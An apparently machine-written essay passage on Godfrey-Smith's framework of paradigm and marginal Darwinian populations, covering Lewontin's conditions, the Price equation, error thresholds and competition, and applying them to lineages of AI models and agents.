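# Paradigm and marginal Darwinian populations applied to AI lineages

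## Natural selection as a matter of degree

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals that carry them survive and reproduce at different rates. Biologists have applied the idea to genes, cells, viruses and whole species, and other writers have stretched it to languages, business firms and computer programs. A Darwinian population is a collection of things that vary, reproduce at different rates and pass on some of their differences. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that populations can be more or less Darwinian, along several dimensions at once. In doubtful cases, he prefers to ask how much natural selection happens rather than whether it happens.

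People now copy AI systems, alter the copies, and drop the ones that disappoint, so collections of these systems roughly fit the standard definition of natural selection. Whether they evolve in any interesting sense depends on details that the definition leaves out.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard definition of evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) gave three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, where "fitness" means reproductive success or a tendency towards it, not health or strength). And parents' success correlates with that of their offspring (heredity). By 1985 Lewontin had changed the heredity condition, so that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they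 resemble unrelated individuals. Godfrey-Smith's paper *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) shows why the later wording is better. If tall people have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if tall and short people in that generation reproduce equally well, so that fitness itself is not inherited.

Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance, so his three conditions don't require genes, and he applied them to bare molecules. He described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA into a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and some of the mutants spread by natural selection. One of them resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, while without it both doubled every minute. The mutant's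 advantage depended on the chemical, so a biologist who knew only that the mixture met Lewontin's conditions could not have guessed which trait would win.

The conditions do not even guarantee change. Take a population of two large and two small individuals that reproduce without sex. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small. The small ones leave a single small offspring. There is variation, the large do better, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, yet the new generation again has two large members and two small. A formula called the Price equation makes the bookkeeping plain:

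ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait (2 for large, 1 for small), Z̄ is its average, and W is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance term measures how strongly reproductive success is associated with size, and is +0.25. The other term measures how offspring differ from their parents in size, weighted by the parents' success, and is −0.25. The effects of selection and inheritance therefore cancel, and the average size does not change.

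Lewontin wrote that natural selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use, if they divide at different speeds. Suppose that strain A divides every 20 minutes and strain B every 30, and that a flask starts with a thousand cells of each. In an hour A multiplies by eight and B by four, so the ratio of A to B doubles every hour. After one hour A makes up two-thirds of the cells. After ten hours there are about a trillion A cells and a billion B cells, so A makes up 99.9 per cent of the total.

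All of Lewontin's 1970 conditions hold here. The 1985 wording fits the case poorly, because it counts offspring and every cell of either strain leaves exactly two. Godfrey-Smith still regards such cases as clear examples of natural selection, and concludes that definitions of this kind rest on an unstated assumption of a simpler population with synchronized generations. But leaving mutation aside, selection has built nothing new in the flask, which ends with the same two kinds of cell it started with. Nor has A's success harmed B, which has grown a millionfold.

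### Explaining what is common and explaining what is new

In a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation that selection might provide. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and accounts for how common each one is. An origin explanation accounts for how a population came to contain a certain kind of individual at all, however few. The broth example supports only a distribution explanation.

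Godfrey-Smith argues that repeated selection can make mutation more likely to produce new traits. The botanist Hugo de Vries, by contrast, held in the early twentieth century that selection was "only a sieve" for variations that already exist. Suppose a genetic background X, which arose by mutation from an earlier background W, has everything needed for an eye except one last mutation. While X is rare, that mutation has almost no chance of occurring in an individual with X. If X is useful for some other reason and selection makes it common, the mutation has many more chances to do so. To use invented numbers, if the mutation occurs once in ten million births to parents with X, a population with ten such births per generation will wait a million generations for an eye, on average, while a population with ten million will wait about one.

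Selection helps in this way only when the new trait needs several changes, one on top of another. If a trait can appear in a single step against any background, making one background common doesn't make the trait more likely to appear. The absolute number of precursors must also rise, not just their share. When European settlers brought rabbits to Australia, the fittest rabbits multiplied, but so did many of the less fit, because there was room for all. In such a boom, every background gets more chances to mutate. Once resources run short, one type's increase means another's decrease, so a larger share and a larger number go together.

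Philosophers also disagree about the scope of origin explanations. On the negative view, discussed in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, selection can explain why a type of trait arose and spread but never why a particular organism has it. This dispute doesn't matter for AI populations, because the interesting questions there concern kinds of system rather than individual systems.

### Paradigm, minimal and marginal cases

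The broth is a minimal case because it meets the bare conditions for natural selection, whether or not anything complex can result. A paradigm case is a population whose features let selection build new and complex adaptations, such as the populations that evolved eyes and brains. A marginal case meets the conditions only partly or doubtfully. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give most computer viruses as an example, noting that these programs copy themselves at different rates but have no source of new variation.

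The cells of an animal's body are marginal for a different reason. They divide, vary slightly and pass on their variations, but whether a cell can leave descendants in the next generation of animals depends mostly on whether it is in the ovaries or testes. Their distant ancestors were free-living single cells that competed with one another in the ordinary way. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of move away from the paradigm region de-Darwinizing. Daniel Dennett singled the idea out for praise in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book of the same title.

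To place a population between these extremes, Godfrey-Smith uses a set of parameters, of which five matter most here:

- H, the fidelity of heredity, is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- V, the abundance of variation, is how much difference there is among members for selection to act on.
- C, continuity, is how far small changes in a trait bring only small changes in fitness.
- S, dependence on intrinsic character, is how far differences in reproductive success come from members' own features and not from location or luck.
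- α, reproductive competition, is how far one member's extra offspring reduce the offspring of others.

The population in the broth scores high on some of these. Daughter cells closely resemble their parents, and A becomes more common because of the traits of its cells. But there are only two variants, and α is zero because the food never runs out. Lewontin was right that selection does not need scarcity, but scarcity may still affect what selection can produce.

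No particular score makes a population a paradigm case. Dennett approved of this, and thought a good Darwinian should not expect a sharp definition of Darwinism any more than a sharp boundary between reptiles and mammals.

### Three kinds of reproduction

Applying any of the five parameters requires identifying who is whose offspring, which is harder than it sounds. Godfrey-Smith has a permissive account of reproduction and sorts reproducers into three broad kinds.

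A simple reproducer uses its own machinery to reproduce and has no parts that can do the same. The usual example is a dividing bacterium. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, as an animal's cells do. Some cases are hard to classify. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits, it is far from clear that the herd itself has reproduced, rather than just the buffalo in it. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself. A retrovirus such as HIV gets its genetic sequence copied into the DNA of a cell, which then makes the new virus particles.

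Software, like a virus, relies on something else to copy it. An operating system reads the pattern stored in a file and writes it somewhere else, usually because a person or another program gave the command.

The philosopher James Griesemer holds that parents must contribute matter to their offspring. A copied file shares no matter with the original, so by his standard copying an AI model is not reproduction. Godfrey-Smith replies that a new retrovirus particle also contains no piece of its parent, except by accident, and that retroviruses plainly evolve. He counts them among the paradigm cases. If he is right, reliance on outside machinery does not by itself make a population marginal, and the fact that AI systems need computers and people to copy them is not enough to dismiss their evolution. Unlike an infected cell, though, a person who copies an AI model generally wants something from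 it.

### From bacteria to AI models

Asking the same questions about AI requires a few terms. A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Training automatically adjusts the weights using a large body of examples. A base model has been through the long and expensive first round of training and can serve as a starting point for other models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on far fewer examples, to suit it to a task or give it a certain manner. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context, which is the text it is working on at that moment. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web or editing files, and work through many steps towards a goal.

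Suppose a company downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on old customer complaints, and runs forty copies that can look up orders and issue refunds. This produces one new model, descended from the base model, and forty instances of it, each working as an agent. A lineage is a line of models or agents connected by descent. Counting models gives a single offspring, possibly with many sister models at other companies, while counting instances gives forty nearly identical siblings that may be gone by the evening. These are different populations and can have very different scores, so it is important to specify which one is meant before asking how Darwinian it is.

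The debate about AI took its present form when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that there will be many AI agents, that they will differ, that new ones will resemble earlier ones, and that people will copy or imitate some more than others. He combined this argument with the claim that selection tends to favour selfishness, and reached a grim forecast about the character of future AI.

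His heredity condition is loose. He calls it retention and holds that it "does not require reproduction". Later systems need only resemble earlier ones through copying, learning or influence, so even a model trained from scratch counts if its makers reuse an old design or old data. The Price equation allows this, because the link between earlier and later individuals need not be parenthood. But a looser link makes the condition easier to meet and less informative about what selection can do. Godfrey-Smith's scale is built around parents and offspring, and a model with small contributions from dozens of predecessors has no clear parent.

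Boudry and Friederich did not deny that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They replied that the conditions are minimal and that populations can meet them to very different degrees. Hendrycks had left open whether new variants would come from copying errors or from designers, and whether the changes would be small or large. Developers also borrow improvements from one another's systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, engineers choose both what to try and what to keep. These features do not exclude AI from natural selection in the minimal sense, since dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith had conceded much the same in 2007, when he wrote that variation need not be random and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. But he added that selection may explain less when variation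 already tends towards what is useful.

There is now fairly wide agreement on that much. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who are more worried than he is, also distinguish AI systems that humans breed from those that evolve without human control. He also reports that both kinds meet Lewontin's conditions. The eye example suggests one reason the degree matters so much. If engineers can add a feature to almost any model in a single step, selection does little to explain where the feature came from, even if competition among products explains why nearly every model soon has it.

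## Inheritance, variation and the fitness landscape

Selection can build something like an eye only if a population keeps its improvements, goes on producing new variants, and can reach the finished organ by small steps that each help. The parameters H, V and C describe these requirements, in that order. A population can score well on two of them and fail on the third, and the score it needs on one often depends on the other two.

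### What offspring keep of their parents' advantage

Animal and plant breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²D

D, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Textbooks usually write it as S, but Godfrey-Smith uses that letter for something else. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit on average. R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

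Suppose a herd averages 100 on some trait and a farmer breeds only from animals that average 110. The selection differential, D, is 10. If the heritability, h², is 0.5, the response to selection, R, is 5 and the offspring average 105. The other half of the parents' advantage came from things they do not pass on, such as good feeding. In the Price equation, the covariance term is +10 and the term for differences between offspring and parents is −5.

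If h² is zero, the offspring average 100 again, however strictly the farmer selects. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, the biologist David Queller described this as selection without any response to selection.

Heritability (h²) is close to what Godfrey-Smith means by H. Richard Burian, who reviewed the book in 2010, called H an analogue of heritability that does not depend on genetics. But h² also depends on how much heritable variation there is. In a field of genetically identical plants, some grow taller because they get more sun. Seeds from the tall plants grow no taller than seeds from the short ones, so h² is zero, even though every plant copies its genes almost perfectly. A low h² can therefore mean that copying is poor or that the parents had no heritable differences.

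### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve a long sequence. Imagine molecules that are strings of L letters, and suppose that copying gets each letter wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1−u)^L. Suppose also that the best sequence makes σ copies for every one that its rivals make on average. If we ignore the rare errors that turn a rival back into the best sequence, it persists only if its perfect copies alone outpace its rivals' copies:

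σ(1−u)^L > 1, or (1−u)^L > 1/σ

With u = 0.01 and σ = 2, the best sequence persists only if more than half of its copies are perfect. At 68 letters, 50.5 per cent are perfect. At 69 letters, slightly less than 50 per cent are, and the best sequence is lost among its mutants. This error rate is realistic for very simple chemistry, since Schuster, in *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution*, gives about one error per hundred letters for copying without enzymes.

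A bigger advantage raises the limit less than more accurate copying does. Doubling σ to 4 raises it only to 137 letters, whereas cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises it to 692. Small advantages need very accurate copying: if the best sequence is 100 letters long and only 1 per cent better than its rivals, the error rate must be below about one in ten thousand. This is a problem for any process that relies on small improvements, because mistakes can undo them faster than selection accumulates them.

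Crossing the error threshold need not mean extinction. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann illustrate this in *Quasispecies Made Simple* with a model of two types. In one example, the first type has three offspring and the second has two, but the first type's offspring mutate twice as often. If the mutation rates are 20 and 10 per cent, the first type leaves 2.4 true copies of itself and the second leaves 1.8, so the first persists. If the rates are 60 and 30 per cent, they leave 1.2 and 1.4 true copies. The first type then gives way to the second, which has fewer offspring but loses a smaller share of them to mutation, while the population as a whole keeps growing.

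The formula for the threshold also assumes that one sequence is highly fit and all others are equally poor. Schuster calculated what happens to sequences of 100 letters under several other patterns of fitness. When each wrong letter lowered fitness by the same amount, there was no threshold, and the population spread gradually away from the best sequence as errors became more frequent. An error does little harm if the resulting sequence is almost as fit as the original, so the fidelity a population needs depends partly on C.

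### Why perfect copying is also a problem

If copying is perfect, no new variants arise, so the best existing sequence takes over and evolution stops. Among a thousand copies of a 50-letter sequence, about 395 contain at least one change if the error rate is one in a hundred per letter, and about five do if it is one in ten thousand.

Eigen and Peter Schuster wrote in 1977 that evolution is fastest at the error threshold, beyond which a population cannot keep what it has already accumulated (quoted in Altenberg 2019, *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*). For most of Godfrey-Smith's parameters, a higher score generally makes a population more Darwinian. H, the fidelity of heredity, is an exception at the very top of its range, unless variation comes from a source other than copying errors.

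V depends on the size of the population as well as on the mutation rate. If one birth in ten thousand produces a mutant, a population with a hundred births per generation gets a new mutant about once in a hundred generations. Each mutant has usually spread or vanished before the next one appears. A population with a million births gets a hundred new mutants every generation, and selection can act on all of them at once. Bull and colleagues also describe how small populations are more likely to lose fit types, because chance plays a larger part in them.

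Low V reduces both factors in the breeder's equation. The farmer cannot find parents that average 110 in a herd whose best animal scores 102, so D is small. If the few differences come from feeding, h² is small too.

The range of possible variants matters as well as the number present. Queller proposed treating each position in a species' DNA as a separate Darwinian population, whose members are the letters that different individuals carry at that position. Godfrey-Smith replied that such a population can contain only four types, because DNA has four letters. Once all four are present, selection can explain how common each one is, but not the origin of anything new.

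### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a possible type of organism, similar types lie close together, and height represents fitness. The parameter C (continuity) measures how smooth the landscape is. When C is low, the landscape is rugged, and a type may do well while its nearest neighbours die.

Selection tends to move a population uphill. On a rugged landscape, the population soon reaches a minor peak and stays there, because every route to a higher peak starts by going down. A combination lock with four ten-digit dials shows how much the shape of the landscape matters. A thief may need 10,000 tries if the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the correct digit. The clicking lock is like a smooth landscape, where each step toward the peak increases fitness.

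The philosopher Kim Sterelny illustrates C with a model of how an eye could evolve. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. They worked out a series of small changes that would turn the patch into an eye with a focused lens, each of which increased the spatial detail the eye could detect.

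To turn these changes into generations, they used a form of the breeder's equation. They set heritability at 0.5, took the typical spread of a trait to be 1 per cent of its average, and assumed very weak selection, with parents only a hundredth of that spread above the average. D is then 0.01 per cent of the average, and R is half of that, or 0.005 per cent per generation. The whole transformation multiplies to a factor of about 80 million, spread over the many parts of the eye, and compounding at this rate takes about 364,000 generations to reach it.

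The figure is only a rough guide. The New York Times (2026) quotes Nilsson as calling the estimate "not precise in any way at all". *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that preliminary tests with different assumptions support the result, but that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. It leaves out the nerve cells an animal needs to use a sharper image.

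The most important assumption for C, which Sterelny picks out, is that small gains in visual resolution bring small gains in fitness. Nilsson and Pelger calculated that the optics can improve gradually. They did not show that an animal with slightly sharper sight leaves slightly more offspring, though this is plausible for many animals. Their model is good evidence that selection can work quickly on a smooth landscape, but weaker evidence about how smooth the real landscape was.

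The model also depends on H and V. A smooth path to a better eye is of little use unless each small gain persists until the next one arrives (H) and the population always has some variation in every part that still needs to change (V).

Sterelny's general argument for small steps is about undirected change. A large random change to a working organism will almost certainly harm it, while a small one has a reasonable chance of helping. The argument applies less well to directed variation, where someone chooses new variants expecting them to work better. An engineer who understands a design can sometimes jump a gap in the fitness landscape that a population of beetles could never cross. Low C is therefore a smaller obstacle for populations with good designers, although engineers also get stuck.

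### Does complex adaptation need replicators?

A long dispute about replicators stems from the need for accurate inheritance. A replicator is, roughly, something that passes on its structure through accurate copying and affects its own chances of being copied. Genes are the standard example. Richard Dawkins held that evolution by natural selection is impossible without replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* explains. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators from interactors, such as whole animals, which deal directly with the environment. Godfrey-Smith (2000) discusses this distinction in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, but his later framework doesn't need it, because a Darwinian population there requires only one kind of member.

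Inheritance does not have to be exact. Godfrey-Smith points out that a population's average height can rise over many generations even if no two individuals are ever exactly the same height, because offspring need only resemble their parents.

Sterelny accepts this, and agrees that Dawkins and his allies were wrong to make replication essential to all evolution by natural selection. He defends a narrower claim, which he calls the Williams-Dawkins Conjecture, after Dawkins and the biologist George Williams. The conjecture is that populations that can evolve in rich and complex ways depend on high-fidelity inheritance, and that every feasible form of high-fidelity inheritance depends, directly or indirectly, on replication.

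A variation on the farmer's herd supports the first part. Suppose the farmer always breeds from animals 10 points above the current average. In one herd, half of any difference between animals is genetic, and offspring inherit the genetic half in full. As long as the variation lasts, the average rises from 100 to 105, 110 and 115, and reaches 150 after ten generations. In a second herd, offspring keep only half of their parents' difference from the original average of 100. The average rises to 105, then 107.5, then 108.75, and never passes 110. If the farmer stops selecting, the first herd's average stays where it is and the second's falls back towards 100.

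Offspring resemble their parents to the same degree in both herds, and the first generation of selection has the same effect. Resemblance is enough for evolution, as Godfrey-Smith says, but a population can accumulate improvements without limit only if it also has something that passes down the generations without fading.

The second part of the conjecture is harder to assess. Godfrey-Smith imagined organisms that digest their genes once grown, then rebuild them from their own proteins just before reproducing. Inheritance would be accurate, but no unbroken chain of DNA copies would connect parent to offspring. He conceded that such organisms are probably biochemically impossible. Sterelny thinks this concession matters, because copying a structure directly from a template takes much less machinery than reconstructing it from something else. Even template copying needs complicated molecules,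 and any account of the origin of life has to explain how they arose. A more elaborate system would make that origin even harder to explain.

The conjecture includes the word "indirectly" because human culture would otherwise look like a counterexample. People can pass on skills accurately without copying anything letter by letter, but they rely on complex psychological abilities that evolved through genes. The qualification makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because almost any accurate form of inheritance on Earth that involves human minds or inventions will depend indirectly on replication.

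Godfrey-Smith did not answer this argument in his reply to Sterelny. He repeated to Queller that any degree of heritability allows a response to selection, and hence adaptation, with or without replicators. He also rejected Queller's suggestion that organisms could count as "loose but good-enough replicators", arguing that a child of two different parents is something new rather than a continuation of either.

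Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, partly reconciles the two sides by distinguishing what natural selection does alone from what it contributes alongside other processes. Selection acting alone requires perfect inheritance, because any failure of inheritance amounts to mutation, which is a different process. Selection can contribute to evolution alongside other processes even when inheritance is imperfect. This distinction explains how the two sides can define the same process differently without either being confused. It does not settle Sterelny's question about which kinds of inheritance can support complex adaptations. The first part of Sterelny's conjecture on that question seems right, and the second is a reasonable generalization from the only biosphere anyone has studied.

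None of this is a problem for a copied computer file, which is as good a replicator as a gene. The dispute matters more when one AI system resembles another because someone trained it on similar data or to imitate the other's behaviour. Such resemblance can support some evolution, but whether improvements can accumulate depends on how much is lost at each step.

### Whether one score is enough

H, V and C are all difficult to measure. Fidelity may be high for one trait of an animal and low for another, so it is unclear whether H should be an average, a minimum or something else. Godfrey-Smith raised this problem himself and suggested giving up precision step by step, scoring populations as high, intermediate or low, or just as high or low. He called the whole space a "heuristic device" and added that a feature can be important even if no single number captures it.

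In her 2012 review of the book, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor raised an objection using two imagined populations. One has a moderately smooth landscape throughout. The other has a landscape that is half rugged and half flat, so that changes on the flat half make no difference to fitness. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every small step in the first landscape changes fitness by 20 per cent, while in the second, half of the steps change it by 40 per cent and half don't change it at all. The average change is the same, but the populations will evolve differently, because the first can climb steadily while the second will drift on the flat part and may get stuck on the rugged part.

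O'Connor points out that coarser scores do not help here, because neither landscape is obviously "high" or "low". The flat half is also a problem because small changes there have the smallest possible effect, which makes it perfectly continuous by definition, but selection has no fitness differences to act on. Describing the two landscapes properly might take two numbers, or many more, and she sees similar trouble for H, V and α. But if every parameter became several, the framework would lose the simplicity that made it useful. She concludes by accepting it as a big-picture tool whose users should be careful about what they use it for.

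Her objection is sound, and it means that a score cannot be used as a measurement to predict what a population will do. It matters less for the more modest aim of explaining why one population produces complex adaptations and another does not. Scores of high, intermediate and low are usually enough for that, as long as each is given with the trait or part of the landscape it describes. If dogs of a certain breed reliably inherit coat colour but hardly inherit temperament, H is high for coat colour and low for temperament, and a single score of "intermediate" would be wrong about both.

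## Intrinsic success and competition for reproduction

A population can have accurate inheritance, plenty of variation and a smooth fitness landscape without evolving anything complex. Its members may succeed or fail because of where they are, or they may have so much room that one member's success doesn't reduce the others'. Godfrey-Smith's parameter S covers the first possibility, and α covers the second. Sterelny welcomed α as a first attempt at a neglected problem, but he was not persuaded that S matters in itself.

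### When success depends on place

S is high when members differ in reproductive success mainly because they differ in intrinsic properties. A property is intrinsic if having it does not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. An organism's chemical composition is intrinsic, while its position on a hillside and its being somebody's cousin are extrinsic. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two animals that are very similar internally. Lightning strikes one, and the other goes on to have a large family. S is low in such a case because nothing about the animals themselves explains their difference in reproductive success.

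Being struck by lightning is not heritable, but location can be. Brushtail possums tend to breed near their birthplace, so they resemble their parents in where they live as well as in their fur and teeth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 possums live in a sheltered valley and 100 on a stormy ridge, and that their bodies do not differ in any way that affects reproduction. If each valley possum leaves 1.2 offspring on average and each ridge possum leaves 0.8, the valley's share of the population rises from 50 to 88 per cent in five generations.

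All of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The possums vary in location, location affects their success, and offspring inherit it, perhaps with very high fidelity. Yet the possums' bodies are the same at the end as at the start. Godfrey-Smith concluded in his book that "other than this physical wandering, not much can happen".

This is because a lineage cannot keep improving a location as it can an eye. Once the possums have filled the valley, they can improve their location only by moving to a better one. Living in the valley also doesn't bring them closer to evolving a new organ, as having the right genetic background would. The cells of an animal's body have low S for a similar reason, and an AI model that people download because its publisher is famous owes part of its success to something outside its weights.

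S also depends on what counts as a member of the population. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that S is low if single letters of DNA are the members, as Queller proposed. Whether a letter spreads depends partly on which letter it is, but much more on the rest of the genome, including the letters next to it, which is extrinsic to the letter. An organism's genome is intrinsic to the organism, so the same differences in success are largely intrinsic when organisms are the members.

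### Selection and luck

Godfrey-Smith also uses S to distinguish natural selection from drift, which is change in a population through chance or accident. Biologists often define drift as a departure from the expected number of offspring for each type of organism. But if every birth and death has ordinary physical causes, it is unclear what an expected number of offspring is. *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting* (Bourrat 2016) shows how Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem by counting change that results from intrinsic differences as selection and change that results from extrinsic differences as drift. A death by lightning therefore counts as drift even if physics could have predicted it, because its causes lie outside the animal.

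This account also explains why drift usually matters less in large populations. If two types of possum have only three members each, one type may happen to occupy all the best trees. With thousands of each, both types will have members in good and bad trees, and the advantages will roughly cancel.

Large numbers do not protect a type from chance if good places to grow are rare enough. Bourrat's example, which he credits to Sterelny, is a huge number of dandelion seeds blowing across bare rock. Suppose there are two types of seed in equal numbers, with no intrinsic difference that affects their success, and only two patches of soil, each with room for one plant. Whether there are a few dozen seeds or a million, both patches go to the same type about half the time, and the other type disappears.

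Bourrat thinks Godfrey-Smith's account is on the right track but needs repair, because some intrinsic properties are themselves the result of luck. If two genetically identical seeds land in different soil, one may grow deeper roots and produce more seeds. Its roots are intrinsic to it, so S looks high, but they grew deeper because of the soil. *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2015) had already proposed that only "intrinsic-invariable" differences should count towards selection, meaning differences in properties that belong to the individual and stay the same at every time and place in its environment. This criterion excludes differences in root depth caused by the soil but includes differences in a gene for deeper roots.

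### Termites, beavers and birds

Sterelny's main objection concerns animals that change their surroundings. Termites live in elaborate mounds and complicated societies, and beavers depend on their dams and lodges. Living behind a deep, secure dam is not an intrinsic property of a beaver. But some ancestors of today's beavers must have built worse dams than others and left fewer young as a result, and cumulative selection on such differences produced the dam-building of modern beavers. So it seems that extrinsic differences in success can lead to very complex adaptations.

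He therefore separates relations that merely happen to an animal from relations that it makes and maintains. He also suggests that S measures the wrong thing, and that why offspring resemble their parents may be what matters, whether or not the trait they share is intrinsic. Valley possums resemble their parents in location because both happen to live in the valley, whereas beavers resemble their parents in the quality of their dams largely because of what they inherit and how they develop.

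On this view, intrinsic traits seem special because the inside of an animal's body is more stable than the world outside it. Traits that develop inside the body therefore tend to develop reliably, and offspring tend to have them if their parents did. Extrinsic traits are usually less reliable, but animals can sometimes control their surroundings well enough to make up the difference. Sterelny thinks such cases are neither rare nor unimportant.

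He also doubted that the word "intrinsic" is clear enough for this use. A rat's taste in food depends on its mother and its early experience as well as on its genes. Godfrey-Smith replied that a preference is an intrinsic property whatever caused it, although the cause may affect how heritable the preference is.

He found another of Sterelny's examples more awkward. In some courtship displays, such as that of the great crested grebe, probably neither bird knows the whole routine. Each responds to its partner's last move, so a male with the wrong partner could not perform even his own part. His ability to perform it is therefore not intrinsic to him.

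Godfrey-Smith answers that this changes what needs explaining. Each sex evolved a set of responses, and the display appears when the two sexes interact. He calls this a co-evolutionary origin explanation, in contrast to a direct one, in which a single population changes until it contains something new. He explains the partnership between bullhorn acacias and the ants that live in them in the same way. The trees house the ants, some also feed them, and the ants guard the trees. The ants and trees reproduce separately, not as pairs, but each population is part of the environment in which the other evolves.

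Godfrey-Smith's reply does not discuss the termites, the beavers, or the suggestion about the causes of resemblance. His remarks about rats point to a possible answer, which is that the disposition to build good dams is intrinsic to a beaver even though the dam is not. If two beavers swapped streams and the better builder still built the better dam, the difference would lie in the beavers. This answer is less convincing for a young beaver that takes over its parents' lodge, or for a termite in a mound that thousands of others built.

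Sterelny's version seems to better explain why S matters. It agrees with Godfrey-Smith's about the possums and gives a more natural account of the termites. In practice, we can test for both by imagining a successful member and its offspring moving somewhere else. The valley possums would lose their advantage on the ridge, but good dam-builders would probably keep theirs in any suitable stream.

### Places that only one can fill

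The parameter α measures reproductive competition. On a cliff where all 100 nesting ledges are occupied, α is high, because if one pair of gulls raises an extra chick that later takes a ledge, another gull's chick must go without one.

S concerns the causes of differences in success, so competition need not lower it, even though a gull's rivals are not intrinsic to it. If every gull faces the same rivals, differences in their success must come from something else, such as their strength. S falls when rivals are unevenly distributed, so that a weak gull with weaker neighbours does better than a strong gull with stronger ones.

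Sterelny adds that strong competition magnifies advantages. If every member of a population competes with every other, the success of an unusually fit new variant reduces how much all the others reproduce. When there is plenty of room, as in Lewontin's flask of bacteria, the others multiply too.

### How rivals' deaths help to explain a trait

Competition also bears on the negative view, defended chiefly by the philosopher Elliott Sober, that selection never explains why a particular organism has a trait. Suppose that a mutation gives a female a useful trait, A. Her brother lacks it and dies young, while she survives and passes A to her daughter. According to Sober, the daughter has A because of mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death has nothing to do with it. He compared selection to a school class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why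 everyone in the class can read, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can. Sam can read because, say, his grandmother often read with him.

Nanay (2005), in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, replied that this would be right if resources were unlimited. If there is only enough food for one of the two siblings, the sister lives long enough to reproduce only because her brother dies, so his death helps explain her daughter's trait.

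Nanay extends the argument to a population that can never exceed 100. In an invented example, 10 adults have trait A and 90 have trait B, and each produces two young and then dies. Trait A protects against a disease and has no other effect. Without the disease, 20 young with A and 180 with B compete for 100 places, and about 10 places go to A. If the disease kills half of the young with B, only 110 young remain, and about 18 places go to A. If there were room for everyone, 20 young with A would grow up whether or not the disease killed any of the others.

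So A is most numerous when there is room for all, but the deaths of its rivals then add nothing to its numbers. When space is short, those deaths nearly double the number of adults with A. If A is one mutation away from a more complex trait, that mutation has nearly twice as many chances to occur in the next generation. Selection against B can therefore help produce a new trait in a lineage that never had B.

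Nanay considers several objections to his chain of reasoning, including that dependence does not always carry over from one step to the next. For example, someone might survive a falling boulder by ducking. They would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and they would not have survived if they had not ducked, but they would have survived if the boulder had not fallen. The inference fails because the claim that their survival depended on ducking assumes that the boulder fell. Nanay answers that all the steps in his own argument assume the same background of biological laws and limited resources.

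Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If falling bricks had killed the uncles, their deaths would also have left more food for the mother, and so would help explain the daughter's trait. Nanay accepts this, but the explanation would not involve selection, because the uncles did not die for lack of the trait. Nor does selection for A explain an unrelated trait the daughter also inherited, unless carriers of A are especially likely to have it. The deaths of organisms without A make room for organisms with A, so another trait benefits only to the extent that it is correlated with A.

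Nanay doubts that growth in unlimited broth counts as selection. He is willing to set such cases aside because unlimited growth soon creates its own limits. For example, if each cell weighed a trillionth of a gram, the faster strain in Lewontin's flask would weigh nearly five million tonnes after a day.

He also leaves aside selection that is not cumulative, as when one kind of clay crystal outgrows all the others in a pool but keeps the same structure.

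Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, objected that Nanay does not address Sober's claim, which was that selection cannot explain why an individual has certain traits when the same individual could have had different ones. The uncle's death may explain why a daughter with A exists, but it does not follow that the same daughter would have existed without A if the uncle had lived.

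This is a fair objection to Nanay as a critic of Sober, but it does not affect what his argument shows about populations. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) points out that Sober and his main opponent, Karen Neander, agreed that cumulative selection is the basic way in which random variation leads to adaptations. Neander thought selection had a positive role because it is cumulative, whereas Nanay emphasized scarcity. Both cumulative selection and scarcity matter for the evolution of new kinds of thing.

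### Measuring who competes with whom

Sterelny raised the more practical problem of where one population ends and another begins. Possums live on Black Mountain in Canberra and on nearby Mount Ainslie, but the two groups seldom meet because part of the city lies between them. A single α for all the possums should reflect this separation.

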